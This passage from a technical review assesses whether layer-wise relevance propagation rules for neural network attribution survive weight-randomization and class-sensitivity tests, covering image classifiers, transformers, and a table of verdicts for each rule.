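In the table's example, P is 5 and N is 3, so β is 1.5 and the scores are 4, 1 and −3, the same as under the basic rule. The two rules agree for any active neuron without a bias term, except where Binder and colleagues cap β at 3. (Their supplement gives the denominator of β as P + N, probably a sign error, since β would then stay below 0.5 and never reach the cap.) A good result for the capped rule is therefore weak support for a rule that leaves out negative contributions.

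### Changing the class instead of the weights

The defenders' objection that nobody deploys a randomized network does not apply to comparing explanations for different classes. Each logit has its own weights in the last layer, so explaining a different class replaces one set of trained weights with another. This resembles randomizing the last layer but uses only the deployed network.

Sixt and colleagues compared the map for each image's correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class. For the methods that converged, SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1. For the others, it was between 0.4 and 0.8. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, they computed α1β0 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on VGG-16 and scaled both to the range from 0 to 1. The L1 norm of their difference was 0.000371.

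Some similarity between the maps for different classes is legitimate, since all logits use the same features, and noise may have lowered the SSIM of the gradient methods. But the network can tell cats from dogs, and someone looking at two nearly identical maps could not learn which animal supported which answer. Binder and colleagues published LRP maps of logits only for the correct class, so those maps cannot show whether the γ rule or the mixtures distinguish one class from another.

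Other researchers had noticed the insensitivity to class before 2020 and tried to correct it. Contrastive LRP subtracts a map for the other classes from the map for the chosen one. According to Sixt and colleagues, this enlarges the small remaining difference but does not stop the convergence.

They suggest that the problem went unnoticed for so long partly because most benchmark photographs show a single object. The problem may also do little harm in some applications. For example, researchers have used α1β0 to locate signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where small local features are informative and there is no evidence for a competing class. This exception is reasonable, but it depends on knowing in advance that the relevant features all support the same class.

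### Maps as a record of the input

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) offer a different defence in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. They accept that these maps hardly respond to random weights but deny that this makes them useless. In their view, the maps show the input information that the network uses in its decision, not the importance of each pixel. The theory covers guided backpropagation, the related method RectGrad, deep Taylor decomposition and α1β0, the only LRP rule they consider.

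All these methods discard negative terms during the backward pass. Nie and colleagues showed that this makes guided backpropagation approximately recover the image when the weights are random and normally distributed. For a network with one hidden layer, Zheng and colleagues extend the result to the other methods and to any random weights with no preferred direction. They add a second theorem to explain how the resemblance carries over from layer to layer.

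On VGG-16, weights drawn from a ring-shaped distribution with no preferred direction gave maps that resembled the input about as much as those from normally distributed weights. Weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 gave maps that resembled the input much less, as the new theory predicts.

Zheng and colleagues also tried to refute Sixt and colleagues' explanation. They removed most of the weights instead of randomizing the upper layers, keeping only 0.25% of the input neurons in a dense layer and the first row and column of each convolutional filter. The maps lost much of their content, which they took as proof that the maps do depend on the upper layers. This does not contradict the theorem, because removing so many weights can create zero columns and columns at right angles, both of which the theorem excludes. They also objected, fairly, that non-negative matrices cannot explain guided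 backpropagation, though Sixt and colleagues had already treated that method as a different kind of failure.

The evidence against Binder and colleagues is more persuasive. Zheng and colleagues started the backward pass from either the largest 10% of a layer's activations or the smallest 10% of those above zero. The two choices gave different maps from the lower layers of VGG-16, but the difference disappeared from the higher layers. Large activations therefore cannot be the main reason that these maps survive randomization. Binder and colleagues may still be right that large activations should dominate a correct map, but these methods would produce similar maps even if large activations did not.

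Zheng and colleagues applied their interpretation by feeding the maps back into a network as if they were images and measuring how much the evidence for its decision changed. On CIFAR-10, the results for a ResNet-18 fell into two clusters. When the map alone preserved the original decision, that decision was more likely to be correct. This use is promising and does not require the map to rank pixels by importance. But they tested it only with guided backpropagation, so the results do not yet support any LRP rule.

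Calling the maps a record of the information *used in the decision* also goes too far. In the paper's own experiments, the random network reproduced the image more completely than the trained one, although its decisions were arbitrary. "Information that the layers let through" would be more accurate. In one example, VGG-16 mistook a loupe for a tub, and the map highlighted a drain. If the map is nearly the same for every class, the drain would also stand out in an explanation of "loupe", so the map alone could not show that the drain caused the error.

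### LRP on transformers

The results for image classifiers do not carry over directly to transformers, which need additional rules. A transformer repeatedly rescales its activations through layer normalization, which makes its output partly insensitive to their overall size. If scaling a function's input does not change its output, its gradient × input scores always add up to zero. *HiLRP* (2026) therefore treats the number that layer normalization divides by as a constant. This preserves the total score but breaks the equality with gradient × input, so the conclusion about the basic rule has to be established again for transformers.

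The scope of "LRP" also varies between transformer methods. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and did not pass scores through the MLP blocks between them. Such maps can reflect the MLP weights only through the activations those weights produce. The later AttnLRP has rules for the whole network, and *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses them with the ε rule to keep the scores stable. The convergence theorem does not apply directly to the ε rule because the rule retains negative contributions.

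Recent evaluations mostly alter the input instead of the weights. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) adds scores for each token's positional information, which AttnLRP leaves out. On vision transformers, maps made from the positional scores alone performed about as well as AttnLRP's, and combining the two worked best. These results do not show whether either map would change if the weights did.

*Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) comes closer to the question and avoids the objection about networks that nobody would deploy. It fine-tunes 200 copies each of the language models RoBERTa and CamemBERT with different random seeds, selects copies with similar accuracy, and compares their LRP scores on texts that they all classify the same way. A user would probably prefer stable scores here, but a rule that ignores the later layers would also look stable. Low variation between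 the copies would therefore be a good sign only if the scores still changed with the explained class.

Choosing a different similarity measure does not settle the dispute. *Playing the network backward* leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticisms and instead reports HOG and the rank correlation of absolute scores. But noise lowers rank correlation too. No comparison yet appears to randomize a transformer, change the explained class and report the results separately for each LRP rule.

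### A verdict for each rule

| Rule | Verdict | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, and ε when it is very small | Passes on signed scores, like gradient × input, though an outline of the image can survive | Results for larger ε and for transformers |
| α1β0 (z⁺) | Fails, and should not serve to explain why a network chose one class over another | Whether its maps are useful as a record of the input |
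| α2β1 | Fails for the same reason | Networks where it might not converge |
| α5β4 | Partly escapes on VGG-16 but converges considerably on ResNet-50 | Whether any setting avoids both convergence and noise |
| γ | Open | Tests of convergence and class sensitivity at several values of γ |
| Basic rule in dense layers, αβ in convolutional layers | Passes on VGG-16, but mainly by shifting score between regions; still converges on ResNet-50 | A direct test of the version used on ResNet-34 |

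The γ rule is the most important gap, because Binder and colleagues used it for their VGG-16 maps. As γ grows, the rule moves from the basic rule towards α1β0, so it probably starts to converge at some point in between. That point will depend on the network's depth and on how closely its positive and negative contributions cancel, so the same γ may be safe for one network and not for another.
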